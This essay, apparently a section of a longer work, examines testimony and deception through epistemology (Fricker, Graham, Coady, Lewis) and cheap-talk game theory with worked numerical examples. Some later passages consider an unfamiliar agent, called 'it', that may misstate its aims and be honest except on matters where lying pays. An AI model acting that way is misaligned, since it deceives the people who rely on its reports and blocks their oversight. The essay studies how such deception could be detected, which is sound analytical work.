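In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) rejects the idea that hearers have a right to trust any speaker by default. She calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Anyone who understands what an assertion is knows that speakers can lie or be mistaken, and that false statements are quite common on some subjects. She thinks hearers shouldn't ignore this knowledge.

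She agrees with Reid's followers that nobody could show that testimony is generally reliable without relying on testimony. But she thinks a hearer only has to judge whether this speaker is trustworthy in making this statement. The hearer may be able to do that even if the speaker is unreliable in other ways, since someone who is wrong about many things can still be trusted about what he had for breakfast.

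For Fricker, a trustworthy speaker is both sincere and competent on the subject, meaning that if he sincerely made the claim, it would be true. To judge either, the hearer needs at least a rough account of the speaker's psychology that explains why he said it. If a normally reliable friend claims to have seen a flying saucer, we wonder whether she is joking, has gone mad, has fallen for a hoax, or really saw one. Whether to believe her depends on which explanation is best.

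Fricker prefers this to relying on a speaker's track record. She alludes to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects its keeper to feed it every morning until the keeper wrings its neck. She says the chicken would have been less surprised if it had tried to understand why anyone was feeding it. A hearer can make the same mistake with a fraudster who repays several small loans on time before asking for a large one.

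Fricker asks the hearer to monitor the speaker, so that she would notice any signs of dishonesty and respond to them. This is less demanding than security vetting, and much of it happens without conscious thought. The hearer may be unable to explain her distrust afterwards except by saying that she didn't like the look of him. While monitoring, she may assume that the speaker is sincere unless she notices something wrong. She may make the same assumption about his competence on everyday matters such as a person's name or workplace, but not on subjects where people are often mistaken.

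This default looks much like the right to trust that Fricker rejects, but she gives it a different basis. She thinks it holds only because most statements that seem sincere really are, which might not be true in another community. She considers the view that an interpreter is bound to find people mostly sincere, because one rule of interpretation is to attribute no more insincerity than she needs to explain the evidence. Fricker allows that such a rule may apply to an ideal interpreter who has all the evidence, like the one Lewis imagines interpreting Karl. But even that interpreter might need to attribute a great deal of insincerity. And a hearer with only a few minutes' evidence can't use the rule to work out how likely the speaker is to be lying.

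Dewhu (2010), in *Take My Word for It*, argues that Fricker hasn't justified presuming sincerity, because her account falls back on a default that itself needs a better basis. Dewhu proposes that a rule of language requires hearers to take speakers to be sincere unless they have reason not to. Someone who ignored this rule couldn't take part in communication. Dewhu accepts that the rule gives no evidence that any particular speaker is telling the truth. It is therefore of limited use to an interpreter, who may follow it to have a conversation and still want to know whether the speaker believes what he is saying.

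Fricker's account depends heavily on the claim that insincerity usually shows. She writes that there are few "expert dissimulators" among us, so a liar's manner often gives him away. How well people detect lies is a question for experiments, and monitoring a speaker protects a hearer only to the extent that liars can't hide the signs she looks for. Fricker's advice to ask why the speaker said what he did doesn't depend on his manner, so it would help with the trapper even if he lied with a straight face.

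### What should make a hearer stop trusting

Even the strongest defenders of default trust accept that a hearer can have reasons not to believe someone, which philosophers call defeaters. Graham's *What's Wrong With Testimony?* distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the statement is false, as when someone says that Susan owns a dog and the hearer already knows she doesn't. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the speaker as a source. If Phillip says that airlines have banned pets, and the hearer has good reason to think he knows nothing about it, she should stop relying on his word, even though he may be right. Evidence that a speaker is lying is usually undercutting too.

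A speaker's ability to lie can't be a defeater, or hearers could never trust anyone by default. Some philosophers still think it should make us more demanding of what people say than of what we see, because people, unlike trees, can choose to deceive us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Graham has argued that if free choice made people's statements unpredictable, looking for evidence of their honesty wouldn't help either. The other reply is that people can also deceive us through what we see, by making fake objects, yet we don't demand proof that every tree is real.

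The case is less clear when the hearer knows that the speaker stands to gain from being believed. Almost everyone who makes a serious statement wants to be believed, often for good reasons. A mountain guide who says the ice will hold, and is about to lead the way across it, wants her party to believe her but gains nothing from their belief if she is wrong. An estate agent who says a house is dry gains from being believed even if it is damp. The hearer should therefore ask whether the speaker's motive would lead him to say the same thing if it were false.

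If an estate agent's motive to sell would lead him to call a house dry even if it were damp, the motive is an undercutting defeater. It means that his saying so tells the buyer little, but it isn't evidence that the house is damp, because an agent with a dry house would also call it dry. Burge's account seems to allow for this, because he lets a hearer presume honesty only when she has no special reason to suspect that the speaker is acting on special interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise mentions self-serving statements as ones a hearer has special reason to doubt.

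Fricker distinguishes facts that are strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from facts that only cancel the hearer's right to assume he is trustworthy, so that she needs to find out more before believing him. A motive to deceive is normally a defeater of the second, weaker kind, and further information can restore trust. The buyer might learn that the agent would lose his licence for lying, or that he has pointed out damp in other houses he was selling. Graham similarly thinks that used-car dealers are probably more honest than their reputation suggests, because many American states have laws protecting buyers from defective cars.

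But default trust faces a difficulty if every reason for doubt cancels the right to trust. If hearers must look out for such reasons, Fricker thinks they are in effect already assessing the speaker, as she recommends. If they don't have to, a deceiver only has to hide his motive. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson have replied that a defender of default trust can also require hearers to be sensitive to signs of dishonesty. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that the remaining disagreement with Fricker may be mostly about what to call such a view.

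Graham answers that defeaters are less common than philosophers' examples, such as buying a car, suggest. People don't often buy cars, and he thinks most of what we hear in ordinary life gives us no reason for suspicion. This supports trusting people in general, but it doesn't help a hearer who knows the speaker has a reason to mislead her.

Being entitled to believe someone does not guarantee that he is telling the truth. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham explains that on Burge's view a hearer keeps her entitlement even if she has unknowingly moved among people who regularly lie. As long as she has no sign that they are lying, she is reasoning as well as she did before the move. But she will form false beliefs about whatever they lie about, and about what they themselves believe.

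## What can be learned when interests conflict

Graham's trusting hearer reasons well and still picks up false beliefs, because she doesn't know that the people around her lie. Economists who study communication instead suppose that a speaker will say whatever gets him what he wants, true or false, and ask how much a hearer who knows this can learn from him. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe hearers who begin with the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Fricker's advice was similar, but she let the hearer presume sincerity until something seemed wrong, whereas the economists presume neither honesty nor dishonesty.

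### What a claim is worth

Suppose a buyer thinks a house is as likely to be damp as dry. The estate agent knows which it is, and he says it is dry. With probability *h* he is an honest agent, who would have said "damp" if it were damp. Otherwise he is the sort who calls every house dry. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares how likely his statement would be in each case. If the house is dry, he is certain to say so, whichever sort he is. If it is damp, he says "dry" only if he is dishonest, which has probability 1 − *h*. So the probability that the house is dry, given what he said, is

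0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *h*)) = 1/(2 − *h*).

If *h* is 0.9, the buyer should be about 91 per cent sure that the house is dry. If *h* is 0.5, she should be 67 per cent sure, so even an agent who is as likely to be a fraud as not gives her some evidence. If *h* is 0, she stays at 50 per cent, since his word is no evidence.

Since the agent knows the truth, 91 per cent is also the probability that he believes what he said. The probability that he is honest has dropped from 90 to about 82 per cent, because dishonest agents say "dry" more often than honest ones do. But some dishonest agents are selling dry houses, and they believe what they say when they call those houses dry. An interpreter can therefore be surer of what the agent believes than of whether he is honest.

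A speaker is useless to the buyer if he would say the same thing whatever the truth. An agent who always said the opposite of the truth would be as useful to her as an honest one once she recognised him, because his "dry" would tell her for certain that the house was damp. Recognising him could be hard, though, since he might just have mixed up the meanings of "dry" and "damp".

This calculation treats *h* as a fixed fact about the agent, but most people are honest about some things and not others, depending on what they stand to gain.

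### Telling the truth because it pays

Farrell and Rabin give an example in which honesty plays no part. A company, Rayco, wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. One demands high ability, and an able person would do the other badly out of boredom. Sally knows her own ability, while Rayco thinks she is equally likely to have high or low ability. If she is able, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the other is worth 0. If she isn't, the demanding job would make her miserable, so it is worth 0 to her, and the other is worth 1. Rayco can ask her which type she is. Even if she has no qualms about lying, she has no reason to lie, because misleading Rayco would put her in the wrong job.

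Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, so that job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, while the other job is worth the same to her as before. She will claim to be able whether or not she is, so Rayco learns nothing by asking. It gains 1 from putting an able Sally in the demanding job and 3 from putting a less able one in the easier job, so without further information it does best to give her the easier job. If Sally is able, she loses out despite telling the truth, because Rayco has no reason to believe a claim she would also have made if she weren't.

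Her words are cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker gives up nothing to send and the hearer can't check directly. These two examples are extremes, in which talk conveys everything or nothing. In most real cases the speaker's interests partly overlap with the hearer's.

### A roofer's advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of such cases. Suppose a roofer inspects a roof and learns what share of it, *t*, needs replacing, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The owner can't see the roof and thinks every value of *t* is equally likely. After hearing from the roofer, she decides what share to replace, *y*. She wants *y* to equal *t*, and her loss is (*y* − *t*)². The roofer would like a little more work than the roof needs, so his ideal *y* is *t* + *b*, and his loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². The owner knows his bias, *b*.

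Let *b* be 0.1. If the owner believed whatever figure he gave her, he would add 0.1 to the true one. If she allowed for this by subtracting 0.1, he would add 0.2. Each further correction would lead him to add more, so she could not rely on any exact figure he gave her.

But a rough message can. Suppose the roofer says only "small job" or "big job", depending on whether *t* is below or above some boundary *s*. On hearing "small job" the owner replaces the average of what such roofs need, which is *s*/2. On hearing "big job" she replaces (1 + *s*)/2. A roofer who finds exactly *s* must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise, roofers who found a little more or a little less would all want to send the same one. Because his losses are the same on either side of his ideal, he is indifferent when *s* + *b* lies halfway between her two responses:

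*s* + *b* = ½[*s*/2 + (1 + *s*)/2], which gives *s* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* at 0.1 the boundary is 0.3, and the owner replaces 0.15 of the roof if the roofer says "small job" and 0.65 if he says "big job". A roofer who finds that 0.3 needs replacing would like to replace 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of her responses, so he loses 0.0625 whichever message he sends. If he finds 0.2, he would like to replace 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15, so he says "small job". He would prefer to exaggerate a little, but if he said "big job" she would replace far more than he wants. If he finds 0.4, he would like to replace 0.5, which is nearer to 0.65, so he says "big job". Neither of them can do better by changing only their own behaviour, which economists call an equilibrium.

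The roofer can't add a third message at this level of bias. The same condition, applied at every boundary, requires each range of values to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Here 4*b* is 0.4, so the two ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 long. A third range would have to be 0.8 longer than the first, so the three would add up to more than 1.2, but the whole roof is only 1. As *b* rises, the range for a small job shrinks, and it vanishes when *b* reaches 0.25. At or above that level, nothing the roofer says is informative, and the owner replaces half the roof regardless.

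Even two messages reduce the owner's average loss from about 0.083 to 0.031. The roofer also gains from being informative, but he would gain more if he could commit to telling the exact truth. His average loss would then be 0.01, compared with 0.041 when he sends the two messages.

People in laboratories follow this pattern only roughly. In a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) report that in several experiments less information got through as interests diverged, as the model predicts. But when Cai and Wang studied biases so large that talk should have conveyed nothing, speakers told the truth more often than the theory allows, so an interpreter who considered only incentives would be too suspicious of many people. Hearers, however, believed the speakers too readily. Buyers made the same mistake in an earlier experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm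 and Rietz, in which only the sellers knew the quality of an asset. When the sellers could talk, the buyers often believed their boasts and paid more than the asset was worth.

### Whether the roofer is lying

A student in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on this model asked how the hearer should respond to a speaker who lies part of the time. The lecturer answered, "I wouldn't say the sender is lying." He explained that the speaker only reports, correctly, which side of the boundary the truth is on.

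Whether the roofers are telling the truth depends on the words they use. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, points out that the mathematics is the same whatever words speakers use, so long as listeners know how they use them. Roofers who find that more than 0.3 of the roof needs replacing might all say, "Somewhere between three tenths and all of it needs replacing," which would be true. If they all said, "The whole roof needs replacing," almost all of them would be saying something false, but the owner would still replace 0.65 of the roof, because she would know that roofers say this whenever they find more than 0.3.

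Sobel separates three things that people often run together:

- A message is a lie if its accepted meaning is false, as far as the speaker knows.
- It is deceptive if some other message would have left the hearer with beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, the beliefs it produces are a mixture of those the other message would have produced and beliefs that give the truth no chance at all.
- It is damaging if some other message would have led the hearer to a decision that was better for her.

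His definition of lying leaves out the intention to deceive, which the traditional definition requires, so he counts ironic remarks as lies. In support, he cites a study in which Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. His definition of deception is also broader than the usual one, because it includes leaving someone less sure of the truth than she could have been.

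On these definitions, a lie needn't deceive anyone. If every letter of recommendation overstates the candidate's abilities and every employer allows for it, the letters are full of lies but the employers still form accurate beliefs. Sobel discusses a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which a speaker suffers more for telling bigger lies, perhaps because they trouble his conscience. Every speaker exaggerates, but a hearer who understands this can work out the exact truth, and only a hearer who takes the words literally is deceived.

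A hearer can also be deceived without reasoning badly. The buyer made no mistake in being 91 per cent sure that the house was dry. But if it was damp, the agent deceived her, since he could have said "damp" and she would have believed him.

The roofer can harm the owner without lying or deceiving her. Suppose he finds that 0.35 of the roof needs replacing and says, truthfully, that it is a big job. The owner replaces 0.65. She would have done better if he had said "small job", because she would then have replaced 0.15, which is closer to what the roof needs. But "small job" would have convinced her that the true figure was below 0.3, so it wouldn't have brought her beliefs closer to the truth in Sobel's sense. If the same roofer says that the whole roof needs replacing, Blume and colleagues think it hard to deny that he is both lying and deceiving her, even though she knows how roofers talk.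 They judge deception by what she does as a result, while Sobel judges it by what she believes.

An interpreter mainly needs to know how a speaker's words vary with his beliefs. Once she knows this, she can infer his beliefs about as well from a familiar exaggeration as from a truthful but vague statement.

### What makes talk informative again

When a speaker's bias is too large for his words to convey anything, he may still be able to show that he is telling the truth by doing something that would be more expensive or difficult if he were lying. The estate agent might promise to pay for any damp treatment over the next five years. This would cost him almost nothing if the house is dry, but could cost him £10,000, far more than his commission, if it is damp. The economist Michael Spence explained some education this way. A degree can be evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing useful,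 as long as less able students find it harder to get.

It matters whether a signal costs honest and deceptive agents different amounts. If the agent gave every buyer an expensive hamper, he would prove little, because an agent selling a damp house could afford one too. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes signals whose cost depends on what the speaker knows from money that he simply burns, which is informative only if some speakers have more to gain from being believed. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models groups that might cooperate or fight. In this model, free reassurances convey nothing, because friendly and hostile senders alike want the other side to cooperate. Reassurances do convey some information if they cost the two kinds of sender even slightly different amounts.

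Signals like these can be wasteful. Sobel calls behaviour a charade if the speaker wouldn't bother with it when the hearer was already informed. Taking a degree only to prove one's ability is a charade, though employers learn the truth from it. A charade that deceives is a bluff, such as a large bet on a weak hand at poker.

A speaker can also produce evidence that the hearer can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces one family of models to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who assumed that people can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose each seller has a surveyor's report that scores the house from 0 to 100, with higher scores for drier houses, and can withhold the report but can't alter it. If buyers assumed that a house with no report was average, every seller with a score above 50 would show the report. Buyers would then realise that the remaining sellers had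 scores below 50, averaging 25, so those with more than 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only the owner of the dampest house has any reason to withhold the report.

Silence is weaker evidence of damp if the seller may have nothing to show. Suppose that the house is equally likely to be damp or dry, and that the seller has proof of which it is with probability *q* but shows it only if the house is dry. If he shows nothing, the probability that the house is damp is 1/(2 − *q*), the same formula as for the estate agent's claim. A buyer who is 90 per cent sure that he has a report should then be 91 per cent sure that the house is damp, but she can conclude nothing from his silence if he certainly has no report. The interpreter could likewise learn something by asking the rabbit trapper to take her to the stream, because the more easily he could have gone, the more a refusal would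 count against him.

Repeated dealings help because a lie now can hurt the liar later. Suppose our owner is a landlord with many roofs, and she sees the true state of each one when the tiles come off. She and the roofer could agree that he will report *t* exactly and she will replace 0.05 more than he reports, which splits the difference between them. Each loses only 0.0025 per roof. By exaggerating once he could save that 0.0025, but if she stopped trusting his figures and went back to "small job" and "big job", he would lose about 0.038 more on every later roof. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds a similar arrangement, with a truthful speaker and a compromising hearer, even when she can't threaten a punishment that both would later prefer to call off. It also finds that the hearer always does better than she would by ignoring the speaker, however biased he is, whereas in a single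 meeting a bias of 0.25 makes talk useless. The arrangement fails if the roofer is about to retire, or if he would gain more by exaggerating one very large job than he would lose on all the others.

The owner could also ask several people. Blume and colleagues describe work by Krishna and Morgan, who showed that a hearer can sometimes get the whole truth from two biased experts by responding to any disagreement in a way that hurts them both. Battaglini objected that when the experts disagree about a single quantity, this requires the hearer to draw implausible conclusions from their disagreement. He found a better method for questions with more than one part. Suppose a roofer and a plasterer have both inspected a house that needs work on its roof and walls. The roofer wants more roofing done than necessary but has no stake in the walls, and the reverse is true of the plasterer. Under Battaglini's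 method, the owner would ask the roofer about the walls and the plasterer about the roof.

Opposed interests also help when evidence can be checked. For example, an insurer will photograph the undamaged tiles that the roofer leaves out. But according to *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), adding a second informed party may make the first less forthcoming, depending on what it costs them to disclose or conceal what they know.

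Sometimes the hearer can weaken the motive to lie. Blume and colleagues describe a survey technique for sensitive questions such as "Have you ever stolen from your employer?" Each employee rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it lands on six, and otherwise answers truthfully. If 30 per cent of the staff say "yes", about 17 per cent did so because of the die. The other 13 per cent come from the roughly 83 per cent who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 16 per cent of the staff have stolen something. A "yes" doesn't show that an employee has stolen, since almost half of those who say it are innocent. The employer therefore learns about the staff as a whole but not much about any one of them. The technique still depends on a slight preference for following the instructions, because a thief who cared only about avoiding suspicion would say "no" whatever the die showed.

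### What the hearer already has to know

All these calculations assume that the hearer already knows a great deal. The owner, for example, knew that the roofer's bias was 0.1. Suppose it is really 0.3, and he knows that she thinks it is 0.1. He will now say "big job" whenever more than a tenth of the roof needs replacing. The roofs he describes this way need 0.55 of their area replaced on average, but she still replaces 0.65, because she is reasoning correctly from a mistaken belief about what he wants.

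Economists have relaxed this assumption only partly. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, the hearer may not know whether a particular speaker wants her to aim too high or too low, but she knows the probability of each. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), senders' reports move a price, and what the senders gain from a higher price can vary. This makes their reports harder to interpret, especially when the price responds strongly to them. The hearer still knows the average gain and how much it varies. An interpreter meeting an unfamiliar agent doesn't have even these figures. She would have to estimate them from what the agent does, as Lewis's interpreter did with Karl, or from what it says about its aims, which it may have reason to misstate.

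The interpreter also needs to know what the messages mean. Farrell and Rabin note that in their first example with Sally, she could just as well say "swordfish" when her ability was high and "sauerkraut" when it was low, provided that Rayco understood. It would also be an equilibrium for Sally to talk at random and for Rayco to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin dismiss this as absurd for people who share a language, but the incentives alone don't rule it out. Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, concludes that effective communication is impossible without a shared language.

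People can build up a shared language if they have a reason to. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment in which six speakers and six hearers, in new pairs each round, could use only two messages, A and B, which had no meaning at first. Hearers chose correctly 48 per cent of the time in the first round, about as often as by guessing, and 95 per cent of the time by the twentieth. But the two players in each pair won or lost together, and everyone could see which messages speakers had sent in each situation in earlier rounds.

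A record of what a biased speaker says and what turns out to be true can leave the meaning of the speaker's words open. Suppose an interpreter who doesn't know the local language follows some roofers and notes what they say about each roof and how much of it turns out to need work. She finds they use a certain phrase whenever more than three tenths of the roof needs work. She can now predict a roof's condition from the phrase as well as any local owner can. But her notes are equally consistent with truthful roofers whose phrase means "more than three tenths" and exaggerating roofers whose phrase means "all of it". To find out which they are, she would have to hear them use the phrase when they had nothing to gain from exaggerating, and to recognise those occasions she would already need to know something about what they wanted.

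## Whether an agent could deceive about everything

The interpreter who followed the roofers couldn't tell whether they were exaggerating or using a phrase in an unfamiliar sense, but she never doubted that they were talking about roofs. Coady defended this kind of confidence in *Testimony* (1992), arguing that a community whose reports were never reliable would have no practice of reporting, and that nobody could learn its language. If he was right, deception must be the exception in a community as a whole, though perhaps not in what a single speaker says.

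### Coady's Martians

Coady aimed the argument at Hume, who held that we believe reports because experience has shown that they usually match the facts. Coady replied that if experience could show this, it could also have shown that reports never match the facts, which he thought was impossible. In his example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martians exchange sentences about things out of their sight. Human observers can see those things, and whatever the Martians seem to say about them is false. Coady asked what reason the observers would have to think that the Martians "even had the practice of reporting".

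Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, sets out the argument that utterances that were always false wouldn't count as reports. An observer couldn't check them against the facts, because she couldn't find out what they meant. No one could learn the language either. If adults said "rain" as often in dry weather as in wet, a child would never connect the word with rain. Lipton compares the argument to Kant's claim that a universal law permitting lies would destroy itself, because there would then be no promises.

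Lipton doubts that this is much of an answer to Hume. Suppose an observer checks what the Martians say and keeps finding it false. Perhaps she should conclude that they aren't making reports, rather than that their reports are false, but she can't learn anything from them either way. In Lipton's analogy, if negative charge is part of what "electron" means, no experiment could find an electron without it, but the same experiments could still lead physicists to conclude that there are no electrons.

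The argument also proves very little as it stands, because if reports can't all be false, it follows only that at least one is true. Lipton points out that we knew this already, since anyone who says "I am speaking now" is right, and when one person denies exactly what another has asserted, they can't both be wrong. Coady wanted to show that reports are generally reliable, so he added Davidson's claim that an interpreter must broadly agree with the people she interprets.

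But people can agree and all be wrong. Coady himself rejected Davidson's omniscient interpreter, who was supposed to turn agreement into truth, and Lipton suggests imagining a dim interpreter instead, whose beliefs are mostly false. If she has to agree with the people she understands, their beliefs must be mostly false too. Lipton also repeats Fricker's objection that the beliefs Davidson expected everyone to share are too obvious to be worth saying. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples include the beliefs that there is an earth and that bacteria don't study astrophysics. People usually speak to tell others something new, so an interpreter could share nearly all of a speaker's beliefs and still disagree with most of what he says.

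Fricker's objection is especially damaging when the speaker may be deceptive. Someone who wants to mislead a hearer will lie about what she doesn't already know, and Davidson's argument doesn't cover those statements.

### What a learner needs

Coady's point about learning a language is harder to dismiss. A child learns "rain" by hearing it in the rain and "dog" with a dog in view, so the adults around her must usually be honest when they use such words, but they don't have to be right about much else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Graham's in which people are honest and understand each other well, but have mostly false beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings because their perception or memory is faulty. A child could learn to talk from these people and still be told falsehoods about almost everything out of sight.

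*Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* takes this further by imagining brains in vats that a computer has fed the same illusory world since birth. When one brain tells another that a nearby tree has fruit, it is being honest, and the other will seem to see the fruit if it seems to go there. The brains could teach each other a language even though there is no tree. They could discover their mistake if a scientist later connected them to the real world. The review concludes that speakers must share a picture of how the world appears and be generally honest about what they can observe, which is much less than a general guarantee that testimony is reliable.

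The speakers in both examples are sincere, so the examples count against the claim that reports must be mostly true, but not against the narrower claim that people must usually say what they think about things in plain view. An interpreter who suspects deception can still use the narrower claim.

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, as the Internet Encyclopedia reports, used Coady's point to argue for trusting testimony. If nobody could understand speakers who were generally unreliable, then a hearer who understands people already has evidence that they are reliable. The observations that taught her their language support both the conclusion that she understands them and the conclusion that they are reliable. This is a good reply to the complaint that hearers have checked too little testimony, but the evidence is strongest for the kind of talk she learned from, much of it about things that she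 and the speaker could both see.

Coady's argument is also about communities. One man could learn his language from honest parents and then lie to everyone he met for the rest of his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that people can depart from truthfulness only in small amounts, since a liar relies on trust that too much lying would destroy. But an amount that is small for a whole population could include everything that one member says.

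### Lewis on populations that lie

Lewis had to consider untruthful populations because he explained meaning in terms of a convention of truthfulness. His summary in *Meaning Without Use* is that a population uses a language if, by convention, its members are truthful in it and expect each other to be.

Suppose rival crews in a fishing village spend all day on the quay talking about where the fish are, and nearly always lie. Their lies are plainly in English, and would be useless if nobody understood them that way. But if using a language requires being regularly truthful in it, it seems to follow that people who lie more often than not, as these crews do, aren't using their own language.

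In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis dealt with this by limiting the convention to what he called serious communication situations. In these, it is common knowledge between speaker and hearer that:

- the speaker knows whether the sentence is true, and the hearer doesn't;
- the hearer wants to know;
- the speaker wants the hearer to know;
- neither has any other comparably strong desire about whether the speaker utters the sentence.

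Rival crews on the quay don't want each other to know where the fish are, so the convention doesn't cover their lies. But when two men are hauling in a net and one asks whether the rope is holding, both want him to get the right answer. Exchanges like this can settle what "rope", "net" and "fish" mean, no matter how often the crews lie to each other on shore.

This protects Lewis's account of meaning, but only because the convention no longer limits how often people lie when they want to mislead. An interpreter who relies on the convention has to recognise which situations are serious, and to do that she needs to know what the speaker wants.

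*Language Use Without Conventions* questions whether convention keeps people truthful. On Lewis's view, people follow a convention because they prefer to do so as long as others do. But if everyone else is truthful and trusting, a speaker might do better by lying, since the others will believe him. Perhaps people often tell the truth because they fear social sanctions. Truthfulness would then resemble cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by cheating whatever the others do. If so, the amount of deception in a village depends partly on how well the villagers police it.

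### The keeper of the bridge

Lipton presents Coady as failing to distinguish reports that have no connection with the facts from reports that are all false. These are different when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a man who looks after a rope bridge says "The bridge is safe" exactly when it is unsafe, and "The bridge isn't safe" exactly when it is safe. Everything he says about the bridge is false in English, but his words are perfectly correlated with its condition.

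Lewis discussed a population that speaks like this. If people were uniformly untruthful in English and nobody expected anything else, we could equally describe them as truthful in a different language that has the same sentences as English but the opposite truth conditions. If everyone in the valley spoke as the keeper does, the locals would stay off the bridge when he called it safe, and he would be speaking honestly.

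But suppose only the keeper speaks this way, and travellers take his words in the ordinary sense. He may be lying in English, or he may be truthful in a reversed language that he has somehow picked up and thinks everyone speaks. He may also be an honest English speaker who is hopeless at judging planks. His behaviour can help to separate these explanations:

| On a day when the bridge is rotten and he calls it safe | Honest mistake | Reversed language | Lie |
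|---|---|---|---|
| Does he cross it himself? | Yes | No | No |
| What does he do at another bridge when someone he trusts says "The bridge is safe"? | Crosses | Stays off | Crosses |
| What does he do when a traveller steps onto the rotten planks? | Sees nothing wrong | Tries to stop her | Lets her go |
| What does he tell his brother? | "The bridge is safe" | "The bridge is safe" | "The bridge isn't safe" |

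If he refuses to cross, he probably isn't making an honest mistake. But this doesn't show that he is lying, because a truthful speaker of the reversed language would also know the planks were rotten and stay off them. To tell whether he is lying or speaking the reversed language, an interpreter has to see how he responds to other people's words, or whether he says something different to someone he wants to protect.

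The tests also depend on what the keeper wants. A keeper who hated his brother would lie to him too, and a reckless one might cross a bridge he thought was rotten. Lewis's interpreter likewise worked out Karl's desires before his language.

The keeper couldn't excuse himself by claiming to privately reverse the meanings of his words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's definition of making a statement. The speaker must believe that an expression has a standard use in some language and utter it intending the hearer to believe that he means it in that use. If the keeper knows that travellers speak ordinary English and intends them to think that he does too, he is telling them in English that the bridge is safe.

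A speaker's words can also match the facts while misrepresenting her beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia describes an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a woman mistakes every zebra she sees for an elephant but, being a compulsive liar, reports it as a zebra, so her reports are true. Similarly, if the keeper misjudged every plank and lied about each judgment, travellers would find him perfectly reliable. An interpreter who took him at his word would think he believed the opposite of what he did about the bridge, and might notice only when the keeper walked onto planks he had just called unsafe.

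### The perennial liar

Stokhof (2003), in *Lies, lies, lies …*, a short note on Davidson, considers someone who lies all the time. He thinks an interpreter can find such a liar out, because what people say is linked to what they do, and they can't control everything they do. Sooner or later the liar will do something that doesn't fit what he has said. The keeper might call the bridge safe and then flinch when someone pushes him towards it. But Stokhof allows that nobody could find the liar out if he could completely separate his words from the rest of his behaviour.

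That much control would take a lot of effort. If the keeper had called a rotten bridge safe, he might have to walk across it whenever someone was watching, or invent a new excuse each day for staying on the bank. Lies about things that a liar has to deal with himself are therefore hard to keep up. A lie about a bridge in another country would take no such effort, because nobody would expect him to cross it.

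If the keeper continued the act even when alone, and would have done so in any situation he could have met, he would be like the man who pretended all his life to worship a river god. Under interpretationism, he would count as believing that the bridge was safe, but under Lewis's later view he could still count as disbelieving it.

It is also hard to see why anyone would lie about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Burge's remark that "Lying for the fun of it is a form of craziness". Most of what the keeper says in a day is about things like his breakfast and the weather, and he has nothing to gain by misleading people about those. If he lied about them, people would catch him often and soon learn to believe the opposite of what he said. So an interpreter who assumes an agent is rational has some reason to expect that it doesn't lie about everything, but this is no reason to expect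 honesty on subjects where the agent would gain by lying.

### What a deceiver has to get right

A fuel gauge stuck on "full" misleads drivers but doesn't deceive them, because it has no beliefs or aims. An interpreter who says that the keeper is deceiving travellers has to credit him with a mind that works fairly well. He must believe that the bridge is unsafe and want something that the lie will help him get, such as the luggage of people who fall in. He also needs a largely correct view of his audience, including that they understand English, can't see the rot from the bank, and will trust the man who looks after the bridge. If he were wrong about most of this, he could mislead someone only by luck.

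Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, argues that a liar says something untrue on purpose and also insincerely invites the hearer to trust him. Lying therefore requires some sophistication about oneself, language and the people one is lying to.

Under the principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that the keeper can see the planks, is afraid of falling and knows what "safe" means to travellers. If she drops these assumptions, she has no reason to call his false statements lies, since they could just as well be mistakes or sentences of the reversed language. Someone who suspects deception therefore can't simply abandon charity, just as the psychologists who gave students the selection task could find errors only by assuming that the students had understood a great deal.

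A deceiver doesn't have to be right about everything. Ibbieta lied to his interrogators although he was wrong about where his comrade was hiding, and the keeper may have absurd opinions about astronomy. But if the keeper has robbed travellers successfully for years, he must know a lot about planks and about people. His success is evidence that many of his beliefs are true, and also a reason not to take his statements as a guide to what he believes.

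An interpreter who accuses an agent of deception should also say what the agent believes and what it gains by hiding it. Otherwise she can use the accusation to explain away anything the agent does. If the keeper crosses the bridge, she can say he is keeping up the pretense, and if he refuses, that he has revealed what he really believes. She needs to decide beforehand what she would expect to see if he were honest.

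### Honest except about what matters

A deceiver doesn't have to lie about everything, and usually has good reason not to. A review of Coady's book describes an imaginary community that habitually lies to outsiders about its religion. Anthropologists understand the false stories while they still believe them, and understand the community's real beliefs when they eventually discover them. They can do this because the community is generally honest about ordinary things that everyone can observe. The review concludes that massive deception is possible about theoretical and hidden matters.

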